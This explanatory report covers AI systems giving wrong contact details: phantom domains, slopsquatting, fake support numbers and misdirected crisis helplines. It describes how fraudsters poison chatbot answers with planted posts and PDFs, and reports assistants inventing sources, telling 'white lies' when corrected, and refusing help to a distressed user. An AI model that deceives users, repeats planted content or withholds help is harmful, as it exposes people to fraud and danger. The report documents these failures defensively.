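Unit 42's main evidence of real attacks concerns a national postal service that runs an online marketplace. On 8 March 2026, the test produced 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the marketplace's name. Both models produced the domain, and it appeared at every temperature setting. On 31 March, 23 days later, an attacker registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected payment and identity details. Unit 42 had put the domain on a watch list and spotted the registration the same day. In another case, an attacker registered the domain 51 days after the test produced it, and the new site offered a malicious Android app under a postal service's name.

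Unit 42 argues that the attacker and Unit 42's own software both got the marketplace name from a model's prediction. Its evidence is that the attacker built the fake site with an AI coding assistant. But the attacker could have used the assistant to write code and still thought of the name without a model's help.

Fraudsters were choosing such names long before chatbots. SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020) describes an earlier Unit 42 count, which found 13,857 new domains imitating known brands in December 2019, almost 19% of them in malicious use. Many imitations combine a brand name with another word, which *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how models judge domain names, calls combosquatting. *PhishReplicant* (2023), a study of how to detect such names, found that attackers create them in large numbers and had used them against 265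 brands.

One of Unit 42's cases also suggests that fraudsters can think of these domain names without AI. On 1 April 2025 someone registered a domain that added an ordinary word to the name of a large bank in the United Arab Emirates, and used it to steal staff passwords. The test produced the same name 11 months later. Unit 42 treats this as confirmation that models predict fraudsters' choices, but it is equally good evidence that people and models follow the same naming habits.

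Unit 42 describes five domains that someone registered after the models had produced them, including one that had had an earlier owner. It does not report how many of the 250,000 domains were later registered in total, or how often fraudsters register equally plausible names that the models never produced. Comparing those two rates could separate prediction from coincidence, since with a list that long, a few matches would be likely even if no fraudster had consulted a model.

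Unit 42 also does not identify a victim who reached a phantom domain through a chatbot. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists credential theft as a result of phantom squatting, which goes further than Unit 42's evidence. The evidence that planted pages do harm is stronger. OECD's *AI Chatbot Recommendations Abused to Spread Cryptojacking Malware* (2026), another AI-generated entry, describes a campaign that Microsoft researchers identified. Criminals manipulated chatbot answers so that people looking for popular PC utilities went to malicious download sites, and malware from those sites then used their computers to mine cryptocurrency.

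Netcraft and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against the threats they describe. The registrations they observed are matters of record, but their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with phrases like "structurally inevitable", which Palo Alto's Unit 42 uses for some invented names.

### Software that follows its own links

A person who lands on a fake login page can notice something odd before typing a password, but a software agent, in which a model plans and carries out tasks by itself, may act at once. Suppose a company's agent is setting up an automatic notification and writes the address of the notification service from memory. If a stranger owns that domain, the agent's first request may already contain an access key or customer data. The agent also reads the reply before deciding what to do next, so it may carry out any code or instructions the reply contains.

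For these reasons, Unit 42 considers agents the most serious target. Ordinary web filters offer limited protection because many depend on reports of past abuse, which a newly registered domain doesn't have. However, Unit 42 bases its warning on how agents work and documents no case of an agent fetching a phantom domain. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens.

Programmers faced a similar problem earlier with software packages, ready-made code that a project downloads by name from a public registry. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A programmer who installs such a package adds the attacker's code to the project and may pass it on to the program's users.

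Netcraft's 2025 article describes a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain that sent users' payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, all made to look credible to AI coding tools. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI-assisted programming.

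Shopping agents may also fail to recognise fraud. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test of nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, although Claude Opus never did. The test involved a fake offer rather than a fake address, so it provides little evidence about phantom domains, but it suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal when nobody reviews a purchase.

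### Shops that imitate a brand

Shoppers face the same problem as bank customers, but theirs is harder because many legitimate shops sell a brand's goods. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

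According to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), the sites Podqi counted as risky included fake shops, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains, which are harmless until a fraudster takes them over. Podqi counted any mention of such a site, even in a warning. About 9% of all 6,795 answers contained a risky site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it, so roughly 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned the user in 24% of its risky answers, the highest rate of the three chatbots, but about 6% of all its answers contained a risky site and no warning.

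These rates are well above the 1.7% of responses with malicious links in Netcraft's 2026 test. Podqi's wider definition explains part of the gap, and Podqi also asked harder questions. When asked about international delivery and regional sites, the chatbots gave risky addresses in 16% of answers, and they sometimes invented a regional site for a brand that had none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for the goods. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones, so Netcraft's focus on large companies probably lowered its figure.

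Podqi's overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large across thousands of answers. The companies may have improved their filters, or search results may have changed, and either would mean a single figure goes out of date quickly. Podqi wrote the questions and did not observe real shoppers, so its results can't show how many people followed the links or lost money.

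Fraudsters can take advantage when a brand closes its website. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that in June 2026 Ask Silver, a British scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT had linked to copies of Russell & Bromley's website. The shoe and bag retailer had gone into administration in January, and another company, Next, had absorbed it. It no longer had an official site, so ChatGPT should have said so when asked for one. ChatGPT also linked to a copy of the website of Dunelm, a homeware retailer that still had its own site.

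Other security firms have issued similar warnings, with less informative numbers. Norton's researchers reported a 54% increase in malicious content served to chatbots, which is hard to interpret without the starting level. Stark (2026), in *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams*, could not reproduce Norton's example, but further searches turned up at least one shop that looked fake. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) describes ChatGPT results that led to fake shops, imitation login pages and malicious code.

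### Monitoring, defensive registration and lists of known domains

A company can list the names that models tend to invent for it and watch for anyone who registers one. In the marketplace case, this alerted Unit 42 on the first day. But the alert comes only after the registration, and some attackers had a working site up within hours. Someone must then find out who owns the domain and, if it is a fraudster, get it taken down. That can take a long time. Mashood and Nabeel cite a study in which nearly 60% of abusive combosquatting domains lasted more than 1,000 days.

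A domain's owner is hard to judge from its name, because companies register many odd-looking domains for new products or to keep them from fraudsters. Mashood and Nabeel asked four models whether particular domains belonged to particular brands. Without tools, the models recognised only 8% to 26% of the brands' own domains. When they could look up registration records, they recognised 67% to 80% and hardly ever accepted a domain the brand didn't own. These results probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had used the same kind of record to decide which answers were correct. In practice, records that hide the owner's name would cause more trouble. Even in the best run, the model rejected 295 of 1,498 genuine domains, so an automatic system built on it would wrongly flag about one in five genuine domains.

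Companies can also register the likely names before fraudsters do. Unit 42's 250,000 phantom domains, if that figure is right, average about 270 per brand. Registering them would cost each brand about $3,300 a year at an assumed $12 per domain, which is a small sum for a bank. But the list came from two small models and one set of prompts, and Netcraft argues that models will always invent more names. Registration therefore makes most sense for the few names that several models give repeatedly. The company also has to keep renewing these domains, because a fraudster could register an abandoned one while old web pages, and the models trained on them, still connect it with the brand.

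The third defence is a filter inside the AI system. Before an answer reaches the user, ordinary software compares each link's domain with a list of the brand's known domains and removes any link that doesn't match. Unlike a link checker such as urlhealth, this would block a phantom domain even after a fraudster had registered it. The same rule can limit which addresses an agent may contact, which is useful when nobody is watching each request.

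Such a list is hard to keep complete and current because companies keep launching sites, buying other firms and retiring old domains, and no public register records everything a brand owns. Models can't reliably supply the missing domains from memory, since even the best one in Mashood and Nabeel's study got about one domain in five wrong. If a genuine domain is missing from the list, the software removes links to it, which is more likely to happen to a small credit union than to a global bank.

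The list must also tie each domain to a particular brand. The fake Wells Fargo page that Perplexity recommended was on Google Sites, so a list of reputable domains that included Google's would have allowed it. A rule that accepts only the bank's own domains for questions about the bank would have blocked it. That rule is harder to apply to small businesses, some of which run their real websites on the same free services that fraudsters use.

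## Customer service phone numbers

A phone number is harder to check than a web address, which contains a domain name that a careful reader can inspect. Apart from the country or area code, the digits don't indicate who owns the line, and whoever answers can claim to work for any company. Software that checks links against a brand's known domains ignores phone numbers.

### Numbers that fraudsters plant

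In August 2025, Alex Rivlin wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise, searched Google for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa" and called the number in Google's AI Overview. The person who answered knew the cruise line's prices and terminology and the details of the shuttle, and Rivlin handed over credit card details before spotting the fraud. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* also describes a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, whose order from its Instamart service had gone missing. The customer searched for a support number and called the one that came up. A supposed support agent asked them to share their screen and accept a request for money. Instamart has no phone number and offers support only by chat.

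The Swiggy case shows why planting fake numbers works on search-augmented models. Instamart has no phone line, so Swiggy's own site has no number to list, and the pages that best match a search for one are those that fraudsters wrote to match it. If the model finds the same number on ten of these pages, the number looks well supported, even if one fraudster wrote all ten and they amount to a single source. The fact that Instamart has no phone line may not appear anywhere in the results.

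A company that does publish a number is harder to impersonate, but Rivlin's search suggests how fraudsters do it. They can write a page for every phrase as specific as "24 hours usa", and few companies write pages for such phrases. Cuthbertson (2026), in *'AI gave me your number'*, reports that the security firm Aurascape traced planted numbers to places such as Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, alongside wording like "official British Airways reservations number".

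In September 2026, researchers at Vigilance Security described automated campaigns of this kind, which they named Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), their detection system had found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and university websites and on social media. The attackers mixed emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers, which helped the posts get past filters, but AI systems could still read the numbers. Taking a post down did little because AI systems could still find archived copies online.

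People who called these numbers reached a professional-sounding call centre that offered to handle the request but charged far more than the official fee. Someone who overpays to change a flight may never realise that the airline was not involved, so complaints probably understate the problem. But the 374 is a count of targeted brands, and Globes gives no figure for wrong answers, callers or losses. The researchers say they are "working to close" this gap, so they have an interest in it looking large.

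Travellers were still losing money the following month. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how fraudsters break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDF files that Google's software can find but administrators are unlikely to notice. AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, then present the phone numbers in those files as official. Favouring reputable sites gives little protection against this, because the false files are hosted on genuine sites.

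One of the travellers, Marcia Hannon, was arranging flights for six people in their seventies and eighties when Swiss International Air Lines changed one of the flights. The phone number on the tickets did not work. The airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her, and the queue had not moved after more than an hour. Hannon called a number that Google displayed, reached someone at once, and signed a credit card form with the Swiss logo on it. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a company with no connection to the airline. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it.

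### Asking an AI system to confirm a number

Gaudreau, the Canadian who asked Meta's assistant about a supposed Facebook support number in 2024, was right to be suspicious. The assistant confirmed the number and added that Meta listed it as a contact for Facebook and Instagram support, which Willison calls "a total hallucination". The scammers then asked their victim to download an app so that they could help, which is a familiar trick. An invented source can do more damage than a simple yes because it sounds as if the assistant has looked something up.

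Google's AI Overviews made the same mistake with an email address. In *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, a writer for the New Zealand consumer organisation Consumer NZ describes looking up the sender of an email about an infected Android phone. The Overview called the address "a legitimate sender address for security alerts from Google". The writer knew the feature's reputation and asked Google's press office, which most people can't do. The office quickly replied that the address had nothing to do with the company.

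In both cases the assistant belonged to the company whose contact details were in question. Meta knows its support numbers and Google knows its addresses, so a user could reasonably take the assistant's word as the company's. But the assistants evidently did not check their companies' records before answering. Arguing with an assistant may not help. *To avoid admitting ignorance* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Meta's WhatsApp assistant appeared to tell "white lies" when users tried to correct it about a private number it had given out.

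Asking an assistant whether a number is genuine can provide little evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that half the numbers people ask about are genuine. If an assistant says yes to 95% of the genuine numbers and 90% of the fake ones, a yes raises the chance that a number is genuine only from 50% to 51%. If 95% of the genuine numbers and 1% of the fake ones appear on the company's own list, finding a number there raises the chance to 99%. The difference comes from how often each check rejects a fake. An assistant that searches the web may do this badly because it is likely to find the same planted posts that the number came from.

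Having a person check a number does not help if that person asks a chatbot. hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend* gives an affected company's account of how Commonwealth Bank of Australia staff looked up a phone number in ChatGPT and passed it to a customer. The number belonged to a director of Secret Lab, an unrelated company. The customer had probably wanted the chair maker Secretlab, since Secret Lab points out that it does not make chairs. The customer had no reason to suspect that the number came from a chatbot.

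### Numbers that belong to someone else

Like the Secret Lab director, the Spanish engineer who received calls meant for pharmacies and other businesses had not asked ChatGPT anything. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) identifies him only as Fernando. The first message, in August 2026, came from an angry customer who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She later sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Other people asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and where to leave a car for cleaning. One woman asked about a vaginal laser treatment for symptoms of menopause, and her name and photo appeared with the message. A wrong number can therefore expose the caller's private life as well as disturb the person who answers.

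*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) gives two possible causes. Fernando has had the number only since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a business. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, also finds it plausible that the assistants retrieve numbers that web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggests instead that a model may generate the number without any listing to copy from. Models' errors are not evenly distributed, so the same invented number can keep coming up.

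Neither an old listing nor invention fully explains the number. An old listing would normally tie it to one business, not to a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Invention would explain that variety, but Gemini and ChatGPT both gave this number, and they would be unlikely to match by chance when Spain has more than 100 million possible mobile numbers. A web page that showed the number beside many businesses, such as a template with a sample number, would explain both facts. A very simple pattern in the number would also explain them, because different models might well invent the same simple number.

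AI chatbots can give out old personal phone numbers. When a Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT for the reporter's own number, it returned one that the reporter had given up a few years earlier. Phone companies reassign numbers, so someone who calls an old one may reach a stranger.

Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* reports that Gemini gave out the number of Daniel Abraham, a software engineer, as WhatsApp support for PayBox, which has no WhatsApp support line. Futurism reports that Meta's assistant gave out the number of Rob Price, a Business Insider reporter, as its own, so strangers added him to a WhatsApp group and asked him questions in Spanish.

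Belanger points out that people whose number is one digit away from a popular restaurant's have always had to redirect callers. Wrong numbers from an AI system can be worse, because the system may give the same number to people looking for many different businesses. One Reddit user said that people looking for a lawyer, a locksmith or a product designer had called constantly for over a month, and that all of them had got the number from Google's AI. The person getting these calls hasn't agreed to any terms of use or seen a disclaimer, and may learn the cause only if a caller mentions it.

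In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media described a version of this problem in which the contact detail was an email address, and it was correct. *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site had received dozens of clearly AI-written messages over a few months. When staff asked the senders how they had found the site, all of them said a chatbot had recommended it. One man in Russia had lost 13 years of photos and videos when Instagram banned his account. ChatGPT told him that emailing Meta was probably impossible, suggested contacting journalists, gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email.

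ChatGPT's referral reached a newsroom, but a newsroom cannot restore an Instagram account. The suggestion was not absurd, since Koebler says some of the tips were or could be of public concern, though many were not. One person wrote to 404 Media and seven other news organisations because an iPhone showed "SOS" instead of a signal from Verizon, a US phone company. Koebler blames the large technology platforms for making it nearly impossible to reach a human. That fits the Instagram case, but Verizon has a customer service line, so a missing support number can't be the whole explanation.

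### How often it happens

Nobody has published a reliable error rate for customer service numbers. The 36% in the title of Seer Interactive's test comes from a marketing agency whose clients care about how they appear in AI answers. That figure is a reason to run a proper test. Virgin Media O2, a British phone company, reported in April 2026 that AI tools had given fake customer service numbers to millions of people in Britain. Cuthbertson repeats the claim without explaining how the company arrived at it, and a count of people does not show what share of answers were wrong.

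The remaining evidence consists of individual incidents. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) notes that 404 Media's cases do not show how often ChatGPT sends people to journalists. Fernando's eight calls and messages do not show how often the error occurs either. They show that it happens and can recur, but a system that answers millions of such questions could lead to that many calls and messages even with a very low error rate.

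In a simple but useful test, researchers could ask models for the customer service numbers of several hundred companies, repeat each question many times, and confirm every answer with the company. The sample would have to include firms like Instamart that have no phone line, to test cases where the correct answer is that no number exists.

### What Google and OpenAI have done

After the 2025 reports, a Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company was aware of the problem and working to improve results. Android Central reported that Google had also acted against some of the numbers it had identified. Removing numbers one at a time is slow when thousands of new posts appear each day. More than a year later, Couch-Friedman reported that AI Overviews and AI Mode were still presenting scam numbers as official.

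Google told the Vigilance researchers who reported Dark Sourcery that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. This decision concerns only which reports Google pays for, so it is narrower than the denial of liability in the Globes headline. Still, it gives outside researchers less reason to look for planted numbers.

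OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that answers vary from one query to the next. That variation is a poor reason to dismiss a planted number, because a few tests can miss a number that reaches many people. Suppose a fake number appears in 5% of answers to a question. Someone who asks three times has about an 86% chance of not seeing it (0.95³), but if 10,000 people ask, about 500 will get it. OpenAI would need to run the question many times to judge such a report. Its public advice is to check important answers, which leaves the work to users.

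The bystander who received a month of calls sent a formal request to block the number and got no response. Google told The Independent in May 2026 that it had safeguards against showing personal content, reviewed every removal request, and acted when it could verify that the content had appeared and broke its rules. Even if models "cannot simply unlearn", as Cuthbertson concludes, ordinary software could check each phone number in an answer against a list of blocked numbers before the user sees it. Before blocking a number, the system would have to confirm that the requester controls it, which it could do by texting a code.

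### Checking the company's website

The standard advice is to call only the number on the company's own website. This would probably have protected Rivlin. It would have protected the Swiggy customer too, but only if they had stopped looking when they found no number on the official site. People in that situation may well keep searching, and the next search can bring up a planted number.

Hannon had already tried the phone number on the tickets, which was dead, and the official chat queue, which was stuck. The fraudster answered at once. Advice to use the official number does little to help a traveller who is about to miss a connection and has no working official number. The company can fix this by keeping a working number on its tickets and website, or by stating clearly that it has no phone line, which would also give search tools an accurate page to find.

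Relying on another reputable site instead of the company's own is not safe either, because the planted PDFs were on real university and government sites. Android Central recommends looking at the links in an AI Overview, but in these cases a link could lead to the planted post, which would appear to confirm the number.

### Who is liable

Even a company's real website can contradict itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over such a contradiction. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement fares page, which ruled out applications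 after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Consumer NZ says the airline claimed the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but that phrase is Rivers's summary of what the argument amounted to. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its site against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees. Because of two addition errors, the damages were C$20 too low by the decision's own figures.

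The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other side owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Gaudreau's case resembles Moffatt's most closely, because Meta's assistant, inside Meta's own app, made a false statement about Meta's support line. A court might still ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a chatbot's answer about a number that already looked suspicious.

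Rivers's reasoning applies less directly to Hannon, who was not buying anything from Google when it displayed a number for another company. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, so a court would first have to decide whether Google owes a similar duty to someone who runs a free search. Swiss had not supplied the false number. Most of the companies that replied to the Vigilance researchers relied on a similar point, saying the problem was outside their control and responsibility because nobody had breached their systems. That is a reasonable defence against blame for a planted post, but not for a company whose tickets carry a dead number.

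*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but acknowledges that it is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though probably the first of many similar cases. The decision also leaves open how much a disclaimer protects a company. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy, so Rivers never had to decide whether they excluded liability. Google's small print warns that AI responses may include mistakes, and a court could treat that warning differently.

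For now, victims or their banks usually bear the loss. Consumer NZ argues that Google should be accountable for the information its AI features provide, but acknowledges that the company isn't liable for such losses in New Zealand. The group wants a national scheme that would require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to act against scams and set out what each would owe if it failed to. Couch-Friedman reports that banks and card companies have sometimes refunded customers but now do so less often.

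Fernando could not use Moffatt's argument because he never relied on anything Gemini or ChatGPT told him. Data protection law is a better route for him. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, advises people in his position to complain to the provider, ask it to delete the number and go to Spain's data protection agency, since the European Union's privacy law also covers personal data that a machine gives out. People in Europe have a right to ask for deletion, so ClearNym, a company that sells data removal, generalized too far when it told The Independent that victims cannot order an AI system to forget them. But the right is hard to use if a model generated the number itself, because there may be no stored record to delete.

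## Crisis helplines

In published tests, chatbots gave a real crisis line for the wrong country more often than they invented a number. A foreign line may not connect from where the user is. Many studies of how chatbots respond to suicidal users would miss this error because they record only whether a reply mentions a helpline. A chatbot could do well in such a study and still often give users a number that is wrong for them.

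### A test of 29 chatbots

In a study published in August 2025, researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 24 mental health chatbots and five general-purpose ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent each chatbot increasingly alarming messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a tool for assessing suicide risk. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 23 of the 29 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those 23 first gave phone numbers for services in another country.

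Of the 29 chatbots, 79% referred the user to emergency care, but at most five (17%) gave a suitable number before being told the user's location. A study that counted only referrals would have missed how few gave a suitable number.

Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the chatbots gave US numbers at first, and that only just over half gave the right emergency number once they had the user's location. About ten or more therefore failed even with the location, whether "half" refers to all 29 chatbots or to the 23 that suggested emergency care. Some may have had a single American number written into the app, which the user's messages could not change. Others may have failed because the right number was rare in their training text.

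Each product counts equally in these figures, whether it is ChatGPT or a little-used app, so the share of users who would get a wrong number could be quite different.

### A test from London

In December 2025, the technology site The Verge published Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, which describes a smaller test of mostly better-known products. Writing from London, Hart told each chatbot about recent struggles and thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line number. The first replies fell into four groups.

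| First reply | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| UK crisis lines | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| US crisis lines | Character.AI, Claude, DeepSeek, Earkick, Therachat, Ash |
| The International Association for Suicide Prevention | Grok |
| No referral | Meta AI, Replika |

Some of the chatbots that gave US lines also listed a few international numbers or asked where Hart was. Replika ignored the message and chatted about its own name, but gave UK lines when Hart repeated the request. Meta AI refused several times, then suggested services in Florida when Hart removed the mention of self-harm. Meta called this a technical glitch, and Hart's original message produced local resources after the company fixed it.

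Claude gave US lines even though it could correctly identify Hart's location when asked. Grok and DeepSeek replied that they had no access to the user's location, so they would have needed to ask for it. Once Hart mentioned being in the UK, the chatbots generally gave suitable lines. This was a better result than in the Polish study, perhaps because Hart tested larger products and British numbers are common in English text.

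Ash, an app designed for mental health support, gave only the US line when Hart first tried it in October. In December the model's reply was still wrong, but ordinary software now also showed the user a pop-up with the correct local services and a link for finding a helpline.

The companies' explanations suggest why the American default persists. Earkick's co-founder told Hart that the app would have defaulted to US contacts because it had no location, and Ash's maker said the vast majority of its users were in the United States. If 80% of an app's users are American and it gives everyone the US line, the number is right for 80% of users, which may look acceptable, but it is wrong for every user abroad.

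Hart used one message and reported few repeat tests, so the results don't give an error rate for any of these products. They do show that chatbots could give the correct answer at the time, since two of the most widely used ones did so without a follow-up question.

### The older US number

ChatGPT made a much less serious error in the RAND test when it gave the older hotline number instead of 988. According to PsyPost, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions 100 times in late 2024, more than two years after 988 opened.

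The older number, presumably 1-800-273-8255, still works. A behavioral health therapist cited in WTOP's *Reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by Calling 988* (2025) says it connects callers to the same system as 988, and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *988 Crisis Response System* says it will keep working indefinitely. An American who followed ChatGPT's referral would therefore have reached the right service, and a study that counted this number as wrong would overstate the harm.

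The older number still has some disadvantages. It is longer, so it is harder to remember or type in distress. People can also text 988, whereas the Council of State Governments' *New 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline marks first week since launch* mentions only calls when it describes the forwarding. Someone who can't safely speak aloud may therefore need 988.

Other tests also found chatbots giving the older hotline number. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, the early chatbots Bard, Bing and ChatGPT 3.5 all gave a hotline number, but only Bing gave 988. A reply quoted in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health* (2025) also used the older number. Newer models may have switched to 988. RAND researchers ran a larger test in March 2026, reported in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming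 Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Several of the sample replies printed in the paper give 988, but the researchers did not count how often each number appeared.

A helpline can itself forward calls from an old number. Because the lifeline keeps its old number in service, callers still get through if they are given that number from any outdated source, including a model's training text, and no AI company has to change anything.

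### Invented numbers and dead links

Call forwarding can't help when the number never belonged to a helpline. Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by posing as a suicidal customer. Rufus often recommended a hotline, but the number was frequently wrong. Two of the numbers Futurism printed have 11 digits, one more than a US phone number with its area code. Calling one of those two led to an automated error message.

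Both numbers start with 978, which is close to 988, and one continues with 273, which also appears in the older lifeline number. The model may have blended the two real numbers, but Futurism did not investigate the cause. The surrounding text was sympathetic and fluent, so it gave the user no reason to doubt the invented numbers.

Rufus sometimes gave 988 correctly, so a single test could have missed the problem. Amazon had red-teamed Rufus before its public launch, with testers trying to provoke harmful answers. After Futurism contacted the company, Rufus frequently returned what looked like a pre-written message with the correct helpline. A fixed message works well here because everyone in the United States can use the same number.

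Links to helplines can fail too. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026), three clinical psychologists tested the crisis features of six AI mental health apps on iPhones. One app, Youper, gave shortened web addresses that the psychologists could not tap or copy. One of its other links led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another triggered security warnings and would not load. Another app, Ash, sent users to an outside helpline directory that showed which services were open. Four of the apps, including Youper and Ash, adjusted some content by country but did not detect the local hotline number automatically. None of the six showed which languages its listed hotlines supported.

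Unlike most researchers, the psychologists Knysh and Pohrebniak tried to use the links and call buttons. But they acknowledge that their scoring system does not check whether crisis information is accurate or current. An app could earn points for a convenient call button that dials an old or foreign number.

### What newer studies count

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. Each conversation has its own checklist of what a good reply should contain, with about ten items on average. Some items concern recognising the crisis, and others connecting the user to help. Across three runs per model, models met every recognition item in 36,337 conversations, but in 35.3% of these they missed at least one item about getting help.

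A conversation with a missed item could still include a referral, since the missing item could be a particular service or safety step that the clinician wanted. In a random sample of 200 of these conversations, Rein and colleagues found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route at any point, and 18% offered none in the final reply. If the sample is typical, about 2% of the recognised crises received no referral at all (0.353 × 0.055), and about 6% received none in the final reply.

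Those estimates leave out conversations in which the model missed part of the crisis. The 713 conversations with both kinds of checklist item produced 53,475 attempts across 25 models and three runs. The model failed at least one recognition item in nearly a third of them. Referrals may well be rarer in those attempts, since a model that overlooks a crisis has less reason to mention a helpline.

One tested system returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, which suggests that its safety filter was reacting to agitation more than to danger. A benchmark that treats every refusal as safe would count these empty responses as safe, although the user was not referred to any help.

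*DistressBench* can't detect when a model defaults to American helplines, because its checklists are based on US crisis services. AI judges compare each reply with the checklist, and the scoring procedure Rein and colleagues describe has no separate step for verifying phone numbers.

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined when models refer people to professionals or helplines. The study sent eight models, most of them small, 840 short messages covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity and in five wordings. A reply counted as a helpline referral only if it gave contact details. When the message implied suicidal thoughts, GPT-5 Mini and three other models always gave a helpline. Three more models were more likely to recommend a mental health professional.

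An AI judge decided whether each reply contained contact details, but the study's method did not include checking whether those details were correct. An invented number, like those Rufus gave, could therefore have counted as a referral. For example, a small model from Mistral was one of the four that always gave a helpline in response to suicidal messages, but the study does not show whether its numbers were accurate.

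Benson and colleagues note that nearly all the helplines were in the United States, England, Canada or Australia. The models sometimes asked for the user's location and offered more specific help. The language of a message is a poor guide to the right number, because someone who writes in English may live in India or Nigeria.

A correct number can also be hard to find. On average, helplines appeared about two thirds of the way through the reply. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, averaged 885 words before the first helpline. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number in a crisis, and for two of those, the number came two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts.

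Models' responses also depend on how they are used. When Benson and colleagues instructed the models to play a fictional character, referrals fell by more than half for most of them. In Cantor and colleagues' study of 30,000 responses, models gave a direct answer to the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer 4.6% of the time through the companies' own websites and 24.8% of the time through the interfaces that outside developers use. The study did not measure whether helpline numbers were correct, but it shows why a safe reply on ChatGPT's website does not guarantee one from another company's app built on the same model. That app may lack OpenAI's filters and fixed crisis messages.

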